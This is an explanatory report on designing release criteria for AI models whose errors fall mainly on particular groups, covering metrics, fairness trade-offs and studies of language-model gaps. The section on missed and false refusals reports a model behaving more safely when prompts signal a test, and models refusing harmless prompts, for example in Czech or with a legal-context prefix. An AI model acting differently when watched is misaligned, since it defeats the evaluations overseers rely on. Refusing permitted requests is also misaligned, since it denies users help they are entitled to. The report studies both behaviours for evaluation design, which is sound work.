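# Release criteria for AI models whose errors are concentrated in particular populations

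## How an overall error rate can hide a failing group

Release criteria are the conditions that an AI model must meet before its developer makes it available. The simplest criterion is a limit on the overall error rate, such as 2% of all cases. A model can meet this limit while failing a small group, such as speakers of one dialect or patients with one skin tone, many times as often as everyone else, and the overall rate alone would not reveal the difference.

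A release gate is the point at which someone decides whether to release a model, and each measurable condition at that gate is an acceptance criterion. A criterion needs a metric, a limit and a rule about evidence. In a typical criterion from *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, the metric is the difference between patient groups in AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The limit is 0.05, and the whole 95% confidence interval must lie below it. If the interval straddles the limit, the verdict is "inconclusive" and the tester needs more data. The verdicts then determine the release decision. In *AgentAssay* (2026), which covers the testing of AI agents, the options are to deploy, to block, or to send the case to a human reviewer. Inconclusive results go to the reviewer.

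### Who sets the limits

The developer mostly decides whether to release a general-purpose model. Under Commitment 4 of the EU's code of practice for such models (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and decide for themselves whether to go to market. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with that code and with Californian law. OpenAI also describes a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for its Astra model before wider use inside the company.

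Employers choose their own hiring tests and pass marks, but US guidelines from 1978 provide an external check, the four-fifths rule. Stanford MS&E 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes it as a screening benchmark for comparing groups' selection rates. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers choose the metrics and the threshold, and that most may assess themselves, although an independent body assesses medical devices that already need a third-party check. Providers must document accuracy for specific groups, but the Act doesn't specify whether every group must meet the threshold.

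### Counting errors

Take a model that screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. Each yes/no decision has one of four outcomes.

| | Model flags | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 false positives | 810 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the condition, here 10%. The selection rate is the share the model flags, 17%. The false negative rate is the share of sick people the model misses, 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, 90 out of 900, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are sick, 80 out of 170, or 47%.

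These denominators are easy to mix up. The usual definition of the false positive rate divides false positives by the sum of false positives and true negatives, which gives 10% here. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides false positives by everyone flagged, which would give 53%. A criterion that limits "the false positive rate" should state which denominator it uses.

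This model's overall error rate is 11%. A model that never flagged anybody would have a lower error rate, 10%, but would find no disease. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about a skin cancer app with an advertised accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could come close to that figure.

Many models produce a score, and a threshold (the operating point) turns that score into an action. The score is calibrated if it matches how often cases turn out positive, so that about 70% of the cases scored at 70% are positive. Calibration too can hold on average and fail for a group. Suppose 1,000 people get a score of 70%, with 900 of them in a larger group and 100 in a smaller one. If 660 people in the larger group and 40 in the smaller group turn out positive, the total is 700, which matches the score. But only 40% of the smaller group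 are positive. Evaluators therefore need to check calibration within each group.

### One user in twenty

Suppose a model handles one request from each of 10,000 users. Its error rate is 1% for 9,500 of them and 21% for the other 500. That makes 95 errors in the large group and 105 in the small one, for an overall error rate of 2%. The model passes a 2% limit even though over half of its errors affect the 5% of users in the small group.

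The overall rate is each group's error rate weighted by its share of users:

overall error = (0.95 × 1%) + (0.05 × 21%) = 2%

The smaller the group, the less its failures raise the average error rate. If the badly served users were 1% of the total instead of 5%, the model could fail every one of their requests and the average would still be 1.99%. Real release criteria have this weakness. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release process for a language-model application that requires a safety pass rate of at least 95%, and it describes this as near-zero tolerance. If one test case in twenty came from a single group, the model could fail all of that group's cases and still meet the requirement by passing the rest.

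Errors do cluster like this in practice, sometimes for mundane reasons. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, gives the example of the component that decides when a speaker has finished. It relies on pause lengths typical of adult conversation, so it repeatedly cuts off a person who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons. A count of wrongly transcribed words may miss the problem, since the system might have recognised the rest of the sentence correctly if it had not cut the speaker off.

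### Five forms of criterion

There are five basic ways to write the condition. The table applies each to the model with error rates of 1% and 21%, using illustrative limits. The condition in the last row also depends on the error rates of the model being replaced, which we assume were 1.5% and 25%.

| Form | Condition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | At most 2% of all requests fail | 2% | Pass |
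| Subgroup ceiling | At most 10% fail in any group | 21% in the small group | Fail |
| Gap limit | Error rates differ by at most 5 points | 20 points | Fail |
| Ratio limit | Lowest success rate is at least 80% of the highest | 79 ÷ 99 = 79.8% | Fail, just |
| Non-regression rule | No group does worse than under the old model | Both groups improve | Pass |

On the same test data, the same model passes under two forms of the release criterion and fails under three, so whether it passes depends on which form was chosen before testing.

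*Classification* uses the same allowance, ε, in both the gap and ratio forms for selection rates. The gap form requires one group's rate to be no lower than the other's minus ε, and the ratio form requires one rate divided by the other to be at least 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, the ratio form resembles the four-fifths rule. Applied to success rates, that 80% threshold is very lenient. A model with a 1% error rate in the large group could have a 20.8% error rate in the small group and still pass. The example model's ratio of success rates is 79.8%, which would also pass if rounded to the nearest whole number, even though its error rate is 21 times as high in the small group.

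One kind of ratio can even improve while the other worsens. From the old model to the new one, the gap narrows from 23.5 points to 20 and the ratio of success rates rises from 76% to 80%, which both suggest progress. But the ratio of error rates rises from about 17 to 21, which suggests a setback. Every group does better with the new model, yet a report that gave only the error ratio would leave the opposite impression.

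### Two different complaints

The five forms reflect two complaints that a badly served user might make. The absolute complaint is that the model is not safe enough for people like them, and the comparative complaint is that it works worse for people like them than for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction to Joel Feinberg, who observed in 1974 that what a person is due only sometimes depends on how others fare. It draws a rough parallel with US constitutional law, where the due process clause covers the absolute question and the equal protection clause covers the comparative one. Some scholars would reserve the word "fairness" for comparative complaints.

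A subgroup ceiling addresses the complaint that a group's error rate is too high, while gap and ratio limits address the complaint that it is too high relative to other groups. A non-regression rule addresses neither, since it compares each group only with its own past. The small group in the example satisfies the rule because its failure rate fell from one in four to about one in five.

A group's error rate can be too high in absolute terms or higher than another group's, and either can be true without the other. If a model fails 21% of requests in both groups, neither is served worse than the other, but both have grounds to object. If it fails 0.1% in one group and 0.5% in the other, the second group has five times the error rate, but for many uses it would be hard to call the service unsafe. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that measure blood oxygen, overestimate it in some patients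 with dark skin. This is a serious problem in absolute terms, however well the device works on other people, because a reading that is too high can delay treatment.

The distinction also matters for an objection to setting such limits for general-purpose models. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) decline to prescribe outcomes such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because the provider of a general-purpose model does not know what it will be used for. They propose instead that providers study the model and disclose what they find, and that companies building products on it test it close to its users. This argument is persuasive for selection rates, since a difference may be wrong in one setting and proper in another. It is weaker against a limit on outright failures, because a garbled transcript is a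 failure in almost any use, even if the tolerable number varies.

### Closing a gap from the wrong end

Unlike a ceiling, a gap limit can be met by making the model worse for the group it serves better. The developer of the model with 1% and 21% error rates could raise the large group's rate to 21%. That would bring the gap to zero and the ratio to one, but it would add 1,900 errors without helping anyone in the small group. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality.

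Standard methods for making models fairer can close a gap between groups by making results worse for the group the model serves better. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary lung cancer screener that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer first changes the least certain "low risk" verdicts for Black patients to "high risk". This catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, a trade most people would accept. At some point, further changes would reduce accuracy too much. The developer can close the remaining gap with less loss of accuracy by changing uncertain "high risk" verdicts for white patients to "low risk". More white patients then go undiagnosed, with no benefit to Black patients.

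An optimiser reaches this result because the equality condition only requires two numbers to match, whatever their value. If the developer also wants as much overall accuracy as possible, the way to lose the least is to change the predictions for uncertain cases in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran lightly modified example code from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, and saw this under all three equality measures they tried. Reports usually give only the size of the gap, so a reader would not notice these changes.

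*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows how large the losses in accuracy can be. It tested several methods on four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. One method, which sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates, lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both across the population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. On a measure that gives positive and negative cases equal weight, the losses were 5.7 and 3.2 points. When the method narrowed a race or sex gap, accuracy stayed within one point of the original only 1.7% of the time. An ordinary accuracy criterion alongside the gap limit would have rejected nearly all the other results.

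But milder cases still pass. Under the limits in the table, a model with error rates of 0.5% for the large group and 6.5% for the small one passes the average, the ceiling and the ratio limit, and fails the gap limit by one point. If the developer lets the large group's error rate rise to 1.5%, the gap falls to 5 points, the average is 1.75%, and the model passes all four limits, even though the change has added 95 errors and removed none.

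*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain advertisements. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured. It also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities, and the compliance metrics did not prevent this.

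Levelling down can be useful, and US courts have often accepted it. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them, and the Supreme Court let the closure stand. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider this a poor form of equality, but they allow that a temporary loss for everyone can put pressure on those with the power to fix the problem. A release gate works somewhat like this. Blocking the model with error rates of 1% and 21% because of the small group also withholds it from the other 9,500 users, which is justified only if the delay will lead to a better model.

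Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate for every group, such as a lowest acceptable share of cancers found. In the terms used here, this is a subgroup ceiling, and worsening results for the better-served group does nothing to meet it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality condition and adding a baseline for each group. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), on ranking systems, likewise requires that no group's level of objections rise. This non-regression rule would have caught the 95 added errors.

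A non-regression rule with no tolerance would also block some changes that most people would want. Suppose a developer can change the original model so that its error rate rises from 1% to 1.2% in the large group and falls from 21% to 5% in the small group. The large group would have 19 more errors and the small group 80 fewer. The rule would reject this change, although Mittelstadt and colleagues object only to losses that bring the worse-served group no benefit, and the large group's loss may well be necessary for the small group's improvement.

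## Where language models fail some users more than others

The examples so far used invented error rates of 1% and 21%. Researchers have measured real gaps for speakers of less common languages, people with certain accents, disabled people and users who seem less educated. Some of these gaps are wider than the one in the examples. Others have narrowed in newer models, and a few have reversed.

Similar gaps in error rates can have different causes, which call for different release criteria. One cause is too little training data. A model trained on little Zulu text is likely to make more mistakes of every kind in Zulu. The natural criterion is a maximum error rate for each subgroup, and the remedy is more data, because moving a threshold won't fix the problem.

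Another cause is a threshold tuned on the majority. Suppose a safety filter blocks every prompt that scores above 0.8. Harmful prompts score about 0.9 in English and 0.7 in Somali, while harmless ones score below 0.5 in both. The scores separate harmful from harmless prompts in Somali, but the filter lets the harmful ones through because its threshold is too high. A threshold of 0.6 would fix this. The pause setting that cuts off slow speakers has the same fault. Moving a threshold trades false positives for false negatives, so a criterion should limit both in each group.

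A model may also change its answer when a user mentions belonging to a group, even if membership is irrelevant to the question. The group's average error rate may not reveal this if few members mention that they belong. Testers need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user mentions membership, and a limit on how often mentioning it makes the answer worse.

### Less common languages

*HealMed* (2026) contains 1,000 medical test items in each of nine languages, with translations that two bilingual medical experts checked and corrected. It measured the accuracy of 14 models on questions with fixed answers, and compared accuracy in six languages with plentiful digital text, including English and Chinese, with accuracy in three that have less (Thai, Swahili and Zulu).

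Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in the second set. Most of the open models lost far more accuracy, and their overall scores did not reliably predict how much. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B scored 65.0% and 65.3% overall, but Qwen's accuracy dropped by 26.8 points and Gemma's by 9.7.

How languages are grouped also matters. Across the 14 models, accuracy was lower than in English by 5.9 points in Thai, 15.4 in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu. A single limit for "lower-resource languages" would let the smaller drop in Thai offset the larger one in Zulu. On open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher in the three less common languages than in the other six (4.35 against 4.31 out of 5).

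The best models have gaps so small that they are hard to measure. In *HealMed*, replacing machine translations with corrected ones shifted accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu by 4 to 6 points on average, sometimes up and sometimes down. These shifts are about as large as the gaps, so a test that relies on machine translation could create a false gap or hide a real one.

Too little data is a plausible cause of these gaps. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that small models trained on medical data in 20 languages improved on their base models by nearly 40% on average, and more than threefold in the best low-resource case. Medical training alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the three medically specialised models in *HealMed* still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

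People who write in English as a second language may also get worse answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real prompts from Chinese-speaking users into English at different levels of fluency. They rated each prompt from 1 to 4 on scales such as vocabulary and spelling, and 34 open models answered a sample of 5,000 prompts. Each additional point on a scale was associated with an answer rated 0.04 to 0.14 points higher out of 5, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size.

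This design keeps the user's intention roughly constant, which a comparison of real native and non-native users could not do. But a language model imitated the non-native writers, and another graded the answers, agreeing only moderately with human graders. One of the scales also measures how well the prompt develops its ideas, so part of the effect may come from prompts that give the model less information about what the user wants.

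### Accents

Developers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine open systems on about 43,000 recordings. About 26,000 of these came from Fair-Speech, in which Americans of different backgrounds read the same sentences. All nine systems had their highest word error rates for Black speakers.

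The most accurate system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers, a ratio of 3. Wav2Vec2, a much older design, had a ratio of only 1.6 between its worst- and best-served groups, but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%. A limit on the ratio would favour Wav2Vec2 even though it performs badly for everyone, while a ceiling on each group's error rate would favour Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. In a well-known 2020 study, five commercial systems averaged word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The comparison is rough because the recordings differ, but the gap seems to have shrunk in percentage points while the ratio has grown.

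Newer versions can also be worse for one group. The overall error rate of OpenAI's Whisper on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, fell from 12.6% in the medium version to 11.0% in large-v3. But the error rate on the 511 recordings with an Indian accent rose from 13.2% to 19.0%. About half of large-v3's errors on those recordings were added words, many from phrases it repeated in a loop. A non-regression rule would have caught this only if the developer had tested by accent. A test by race might have missed it, because large-v3 had no statistically clear gap between Black and white speakers.

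Good results on clean audio may not carry over to noisy audio. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents.

Natural recordings are more realistic than controlled ones, but they make it harder to find the cause of a gap in error rates between groups. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) points out that different groups say different things, in different styles and over different equipment. These differences can hide a gap as well as create one. Ginjala and colleagues found almost no gender gap on Common Voice, where people read different sentences, but on Fair-Speech, where everyone read the same sentences, one model's error rate was 2.4 times as high for one gender as for another. Shamsaie and Modarressi add further control by using synthetic speech, with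 24 voices all speaking the same 120 texts. This isolates the effect of the voice but risks measuring quirks of the synthesiser.

### Missed and false refusals

A model can fail users by answering a harmful request it would refuse in English, or by refusing a harmless one. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests four small open models for the first failure, with 100 harmful prompts per language. Llama-3.1-8B refused every prompt in English and 7% in Somali. Gemma-2-9B had the highest refusal rate in Somali, at 60%, compared with 100% in English.

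The gap does not always disadvantage the less common language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports refusals of harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. The prompts also carried cues suggesting that the model was either in ordinary use or being tested. The table shows results for English and Kannada.

| Model | Cue | English | Kannada | English minus Kannada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
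| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary use | 80.9% | 63.8% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Explicit test | 91.5% | 88.9% | 2.6 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ordinary use | 71.9% | 93.0% | −21.1 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | Explicit test | 87.9% | 98.0% | −10.1 points |

Gemma refused more harmful prompts in Kannada than in English. For Qwen, most of the gap disappeared when the prompt made clear that it was a test. If a model can recognise a developer's release tests, those tests may show a much smaller gap than users will encounter.

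*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 25.0% of harmless prompts in Amharic and 4.7% in Armenian. After safety training in many languages, both rates fell to zero. In Basque, which was not included in this training, the rate fell from 22.0% to 4.9%. The original model had probably seen too few safety examples outside English.

But how common a language is doesn't fully explain how often models refuse harmless prompts in it. An Olmo model in the same study refused 47.9% of harmless prompts in Czech and only 6.5% in Amharic. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to rewrite hateful text without the hate refused far more often in Spanish than in Chinese.

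A test that uses only harmful or only harmless prompts can't show whether a model's refusal threshold is causing its errors in a language. If the model often fails to refuse harmful prompts in that language but rarely refuses harmless ones, a different threshold for that language might help. If it does badly on both, it is not separating harmful prompts from harmless ones well, and better data is the more likely remedy.

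Language models now rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused none in either language.

### Mentioning a disability

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) paired 234 ordinary questions with 2,106 versions that each mention one of nine kinds of disability. For example, one question is how parents can support children's education at home, and a paired version is about children with vision impairments. Twenty-one models answered the questions, and another model graded the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. The disability version scored at least 5% lower in 23% of pairs for Phi-3.5-mini, 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49% for GPT-4o and 57% for the smallest Qwen model.

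These figures probably overstate the bias, because they leave out the pairs in which the disability version scored higher. If grades fluctuated at random, an unbiased model could score lower on the disability version in nearly half of the pairs. A separate test that counts differences in both directions found a significant drop for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about visual impairment. Some of that model's mistakes were also obvious, such as suggesting Braille to people with hearing impairments.

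Many of these question pairs don't isolate a reaction to the word "disability", because the parent of a blind child needs different advice than the parent of a sighted child. A worse answer may just mean that the model knows too little about visual impairment. A minimum standard for answers to such questions would suit this failure better than requiring both answers to match.

*Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (Panda, Yadav and Malviya, 2026) tested whether mentioning disability changes how models describe the same image. Fifteen models described 200 synthetic images of people, first with no mention of disability and then after being told that the person might have one. The correct description was the same both times, but the second often included guesses that nothing in the picture supported, such as that a man at his desk was struggling emotionally. This happened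 in 94% of pairs for Gemma-3-4B, 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% for GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o wholly or partly declined to describe the person in 42% of pairs, so a limit on unsupported guesses alone would reward a model for refusing. The wording of the second prompt also invites speculation, so these rates may be higher than in normal use.

### Education and expertise

The best-known evidence on education comes from older models. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users almost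 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way.

Recent results are more mixed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers advice on quitting smoking from six commercial models. Five of the six gave fewer facts to users who presented themselves as experts than to novices, the opposite of what the earlier study might suggest. The models also mentioned prescription drugs to teenagers 32 to 67 percentage points less often than to adults. Part of that difference is medically appropriate, so a criterion requiring equal answers would penalise good advice.

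*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions whose answer cannot depend on the asker, such as where a particular scientist studied. It still found that users' descriptions of themselves could make answers less accurate. By contrast, *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports that 25 models gave broadly similar answers to different kinds of user, with an average similarity of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Similarity is a weak test, though, because two answers can be almost identical but differ on one crucial fact.

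Giving a legitimate reason for a request can make a model more likely to refuse it. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 9% of a set of French prompts on sexual topics that looked unsafe but were not. When a prefix placed the request in the context of a supreme court, the model refused 56%. Qwen 3 refused almost none of the prompts, with or without the prefix.

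### Equivalent job applications

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would invite applicants to a phone interview. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points found in a large field experiment with human employers.

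None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear difference. Results for gender followed a similar pattern, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men and most later models favouring women. A gap limit therefore needs to apply whichever group is favoured. The evidence for a change over time is limited because only one model dates from 2023.

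Names are only one way to signal race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A test using one signal would have contradicted the majority of signals about a third of the time.

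This is partly because models respond to wording as well as to identity. OLMo2-7B never identified users writing in African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with this dialect than the other two models' answers did. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) also reports that medical, legal and salary advice shifted with a user's style of writing. A test that only adds "I am Black" to a prompt would miss these effects. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic signals and reporting each result separately.

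Records of real conversations would show which signals users give. But people in different groups also ask different questions, so a raw comparison would not separate the effect of the signal from the effect of the question. One compromise is to start from real prompts and change one feature at a time, as Zhou and colleagues tried to do with fluency. Even then, the test covers only the model's output, not the consequences of its errors. Raman and colleagues give the example of courtroom transcripts, where recognition errors can enter the official record and affect the outcome of a case.

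## Which error rates can be equal across groups at the same time

When groups have different base rates, almost no model that sorts cases into yes and no can have the same false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) for every group, however good its training data. This limits the release criteria available to a developer who finds that a model serves one group worse than another and may want to require equal error rates. Proofs from 2016 and 2017 establish the limit and show which weaker criteria a model can meet.

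### The COMPAS dispute

The results grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received one reoffended.

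Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both descriptions were accurate. The first version of the paper (Chouldechova, 2016) gave false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28% and 48%. The base rates of reoffending were 51% and 39%. These figures imply that about 62% of the Black defendants with high-risk scores reoffended, and about 59% of the white defendants with such scores.

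### Why the three rates cannot all match

Chouldechova's explanation is a single equation. In a group of N people with base rate p, the number of positives that the model finds is

true positives = N × p × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value then fixes the number of false alarms. At a PPV of 80%, for instance, there is one false alarm for every four true positives. In general,

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

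Dividing by the number of negatives, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a PPV of 100%, because the model then raises no false alarms and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

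The table applies the equation to two groups with a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positives | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400 ÷ 500 = 80% | 160 ÷ 200 = 80% |
| FPR | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

The false positive rate is four times as high in group A, however accurate the model is, because the ratio equals that of the odds p/(1 − p), which are 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. If the developer improves the model until it raises only 25 false alarms in group A and 10 in group B, the PPV rises to 94% in both groups and the false positive rates fall to 5% and 1.25%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 3.75, but the ratio is still 4. A better model can therefore meet a limit on the gap between false positive rates but may still fail a limit on their ratio.

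A developer who can't equalize all three rates across groups A and B has to choose which one to leave unequal.

| Unequal rate | Group A (FPR, FNR, PPV) | Group B (FPR, FNR, PPV) |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 20%, 20%, 80% | 5%, 20%, 80% |
| FNR | 5%, 80%, 80% | 5%, 20%, 80% |
| PPV | 20%, 20%, 80% | 20%, 20%, 50% |

Leaving the false negative rates unequal would be very harmful here, since the model would miss four out of five positives in group A. COMPAS has the same problem. Chouldechova calculated that, with equal PPVs, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. She suggests that unequal PPVs may be the best choice in at least some cases. A developer can make PPVs unequal by setting a separate threshold for each group, although the law restricts this in some settings.

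The right choice also depends on what happens to the people the model flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, because the main harm is a missed case. It suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended.

### The same conflict in scores

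COMPAS produces scores rather than yes/no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 70%, 70% are positive.
- Balance for the positive class: positive people have the same average score in both groups.
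- Balance for the negative class: negative people have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem states that scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof starts from the fact that calibration fixes the sum of a group's scores. If 100 people score 30%, then 30 of them are positive, and their scores also add up to 30. Across all scores, a group's total must therefore equal its number of positives, μ. If x is the average score of the negatives and y the average score of the positives, then

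(N − μ)x + μy = μ

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Dividing by N, groups A and B give

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

From the first equation, y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 0.6x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every negative scores 0% and every positive scores 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three fairness conditions but does not distinguish positives from negatives. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it covers human judges as well as algorithms.

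A theorem about scores does not always hold for the decisions people base on them. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* illustrates this with two groups of 50 people, of whom 40 are positive in one and 10 in the other. The classifier flags every positive and one in five negatives, so the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same in both groups. If flagged people in the first group score 95% and those in the second score 56%, the scores are also calibrated. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) presents an algorithm that looks for calibrated scores that would lead a rational decision-maker to decisions with equal error rates across groups. This requires a pair of false positive and false negative rates that is achievable for both groups, and often the only way to get one is to make the model worse for the better-served group.

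Calibrated scores do not guarantee equal PPVs either. Suppose that a system flags everyone who scores above 50%, and that the flagged people all score either 60% or 90%. The PPV is 75% in a group where they split evenly between the two scores, but 63% in a group where nine in ten of them score 60%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method that equalises predictive values. It proves that with this method, if the scores are off by up to 3 points, for example, the PPVs will differ by at most 6 points. An acceptance criterion should therefore specify whether it applies to the score or to the decision.

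Equal selection rates would not resolve the conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold at once. The original model for groups A and B flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

### Keeping calibration and one error rate

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a developer who keeps scores calibrated can satisfy only one equal-error constraint across groups, such as equal false negative rates or an equal weighted sum of false positive and false negative rates. Satisfying two different constraints would again require perfect prediction.

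They count errors in fractions, so a positive person with a score of 70% adds 0.3 of a false negative. Suppose this rate is 40% in group A and 30% in group B, and the developer can't improve the scores for group A. The only way to equalise the rates is to make the scores for group B worse. Giving everyone in group B the base rate of 20% as their score would raise the group's false negative rate to 80%. Doing this for a randomly chosen fifth of the group raises it to 40%:

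(0.8 × 30%) + (0.2 × 80%) = 40%

The scores remain calibrated, but the false positive rates are now 40% and 10%. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no calibrated alternative makes fewer errors. Few hospitals or courts would accept this method, which levels down and adds the unfairness of letting chance decide which members of group B lose their individual scores.

Sometimes even a single error-rate constraint cannot be met. Pleiss and colleagues could not equalise false positive rates on the COMPAS data because the scores for white defendants would have had to be less informative than giving each of them the group's base rate. In a heart disease task, by contrast, a weighted sum that counted false negatives three times as heavily as false positives was already almost equal between middle-aged and older adults, and equalising it did little harm. Where the constraint cannot be met, they recommend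 collecting more data or finding better features for the worse-served group.

### When nearly equal is good enough

Release criteria seldom require exact equality, and small tolerances can make a large difference to which error rates can be matched at the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which the data must approach equal base rates or perfect prediction as the tolerances shrink towards zero. This result does not establish how far the data can be from either condition when the tolerance is, say, 5 percentage points.

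*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values can all be within 5 points of equal across groups when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by 20. This is easier when base rates are close to 50% and when the model is more accurate. With the improved model for groups A and B, for example, false positive rates differ by less than 4 points and the other two measures are equal, even though the groups' base rates are 30 points apart.

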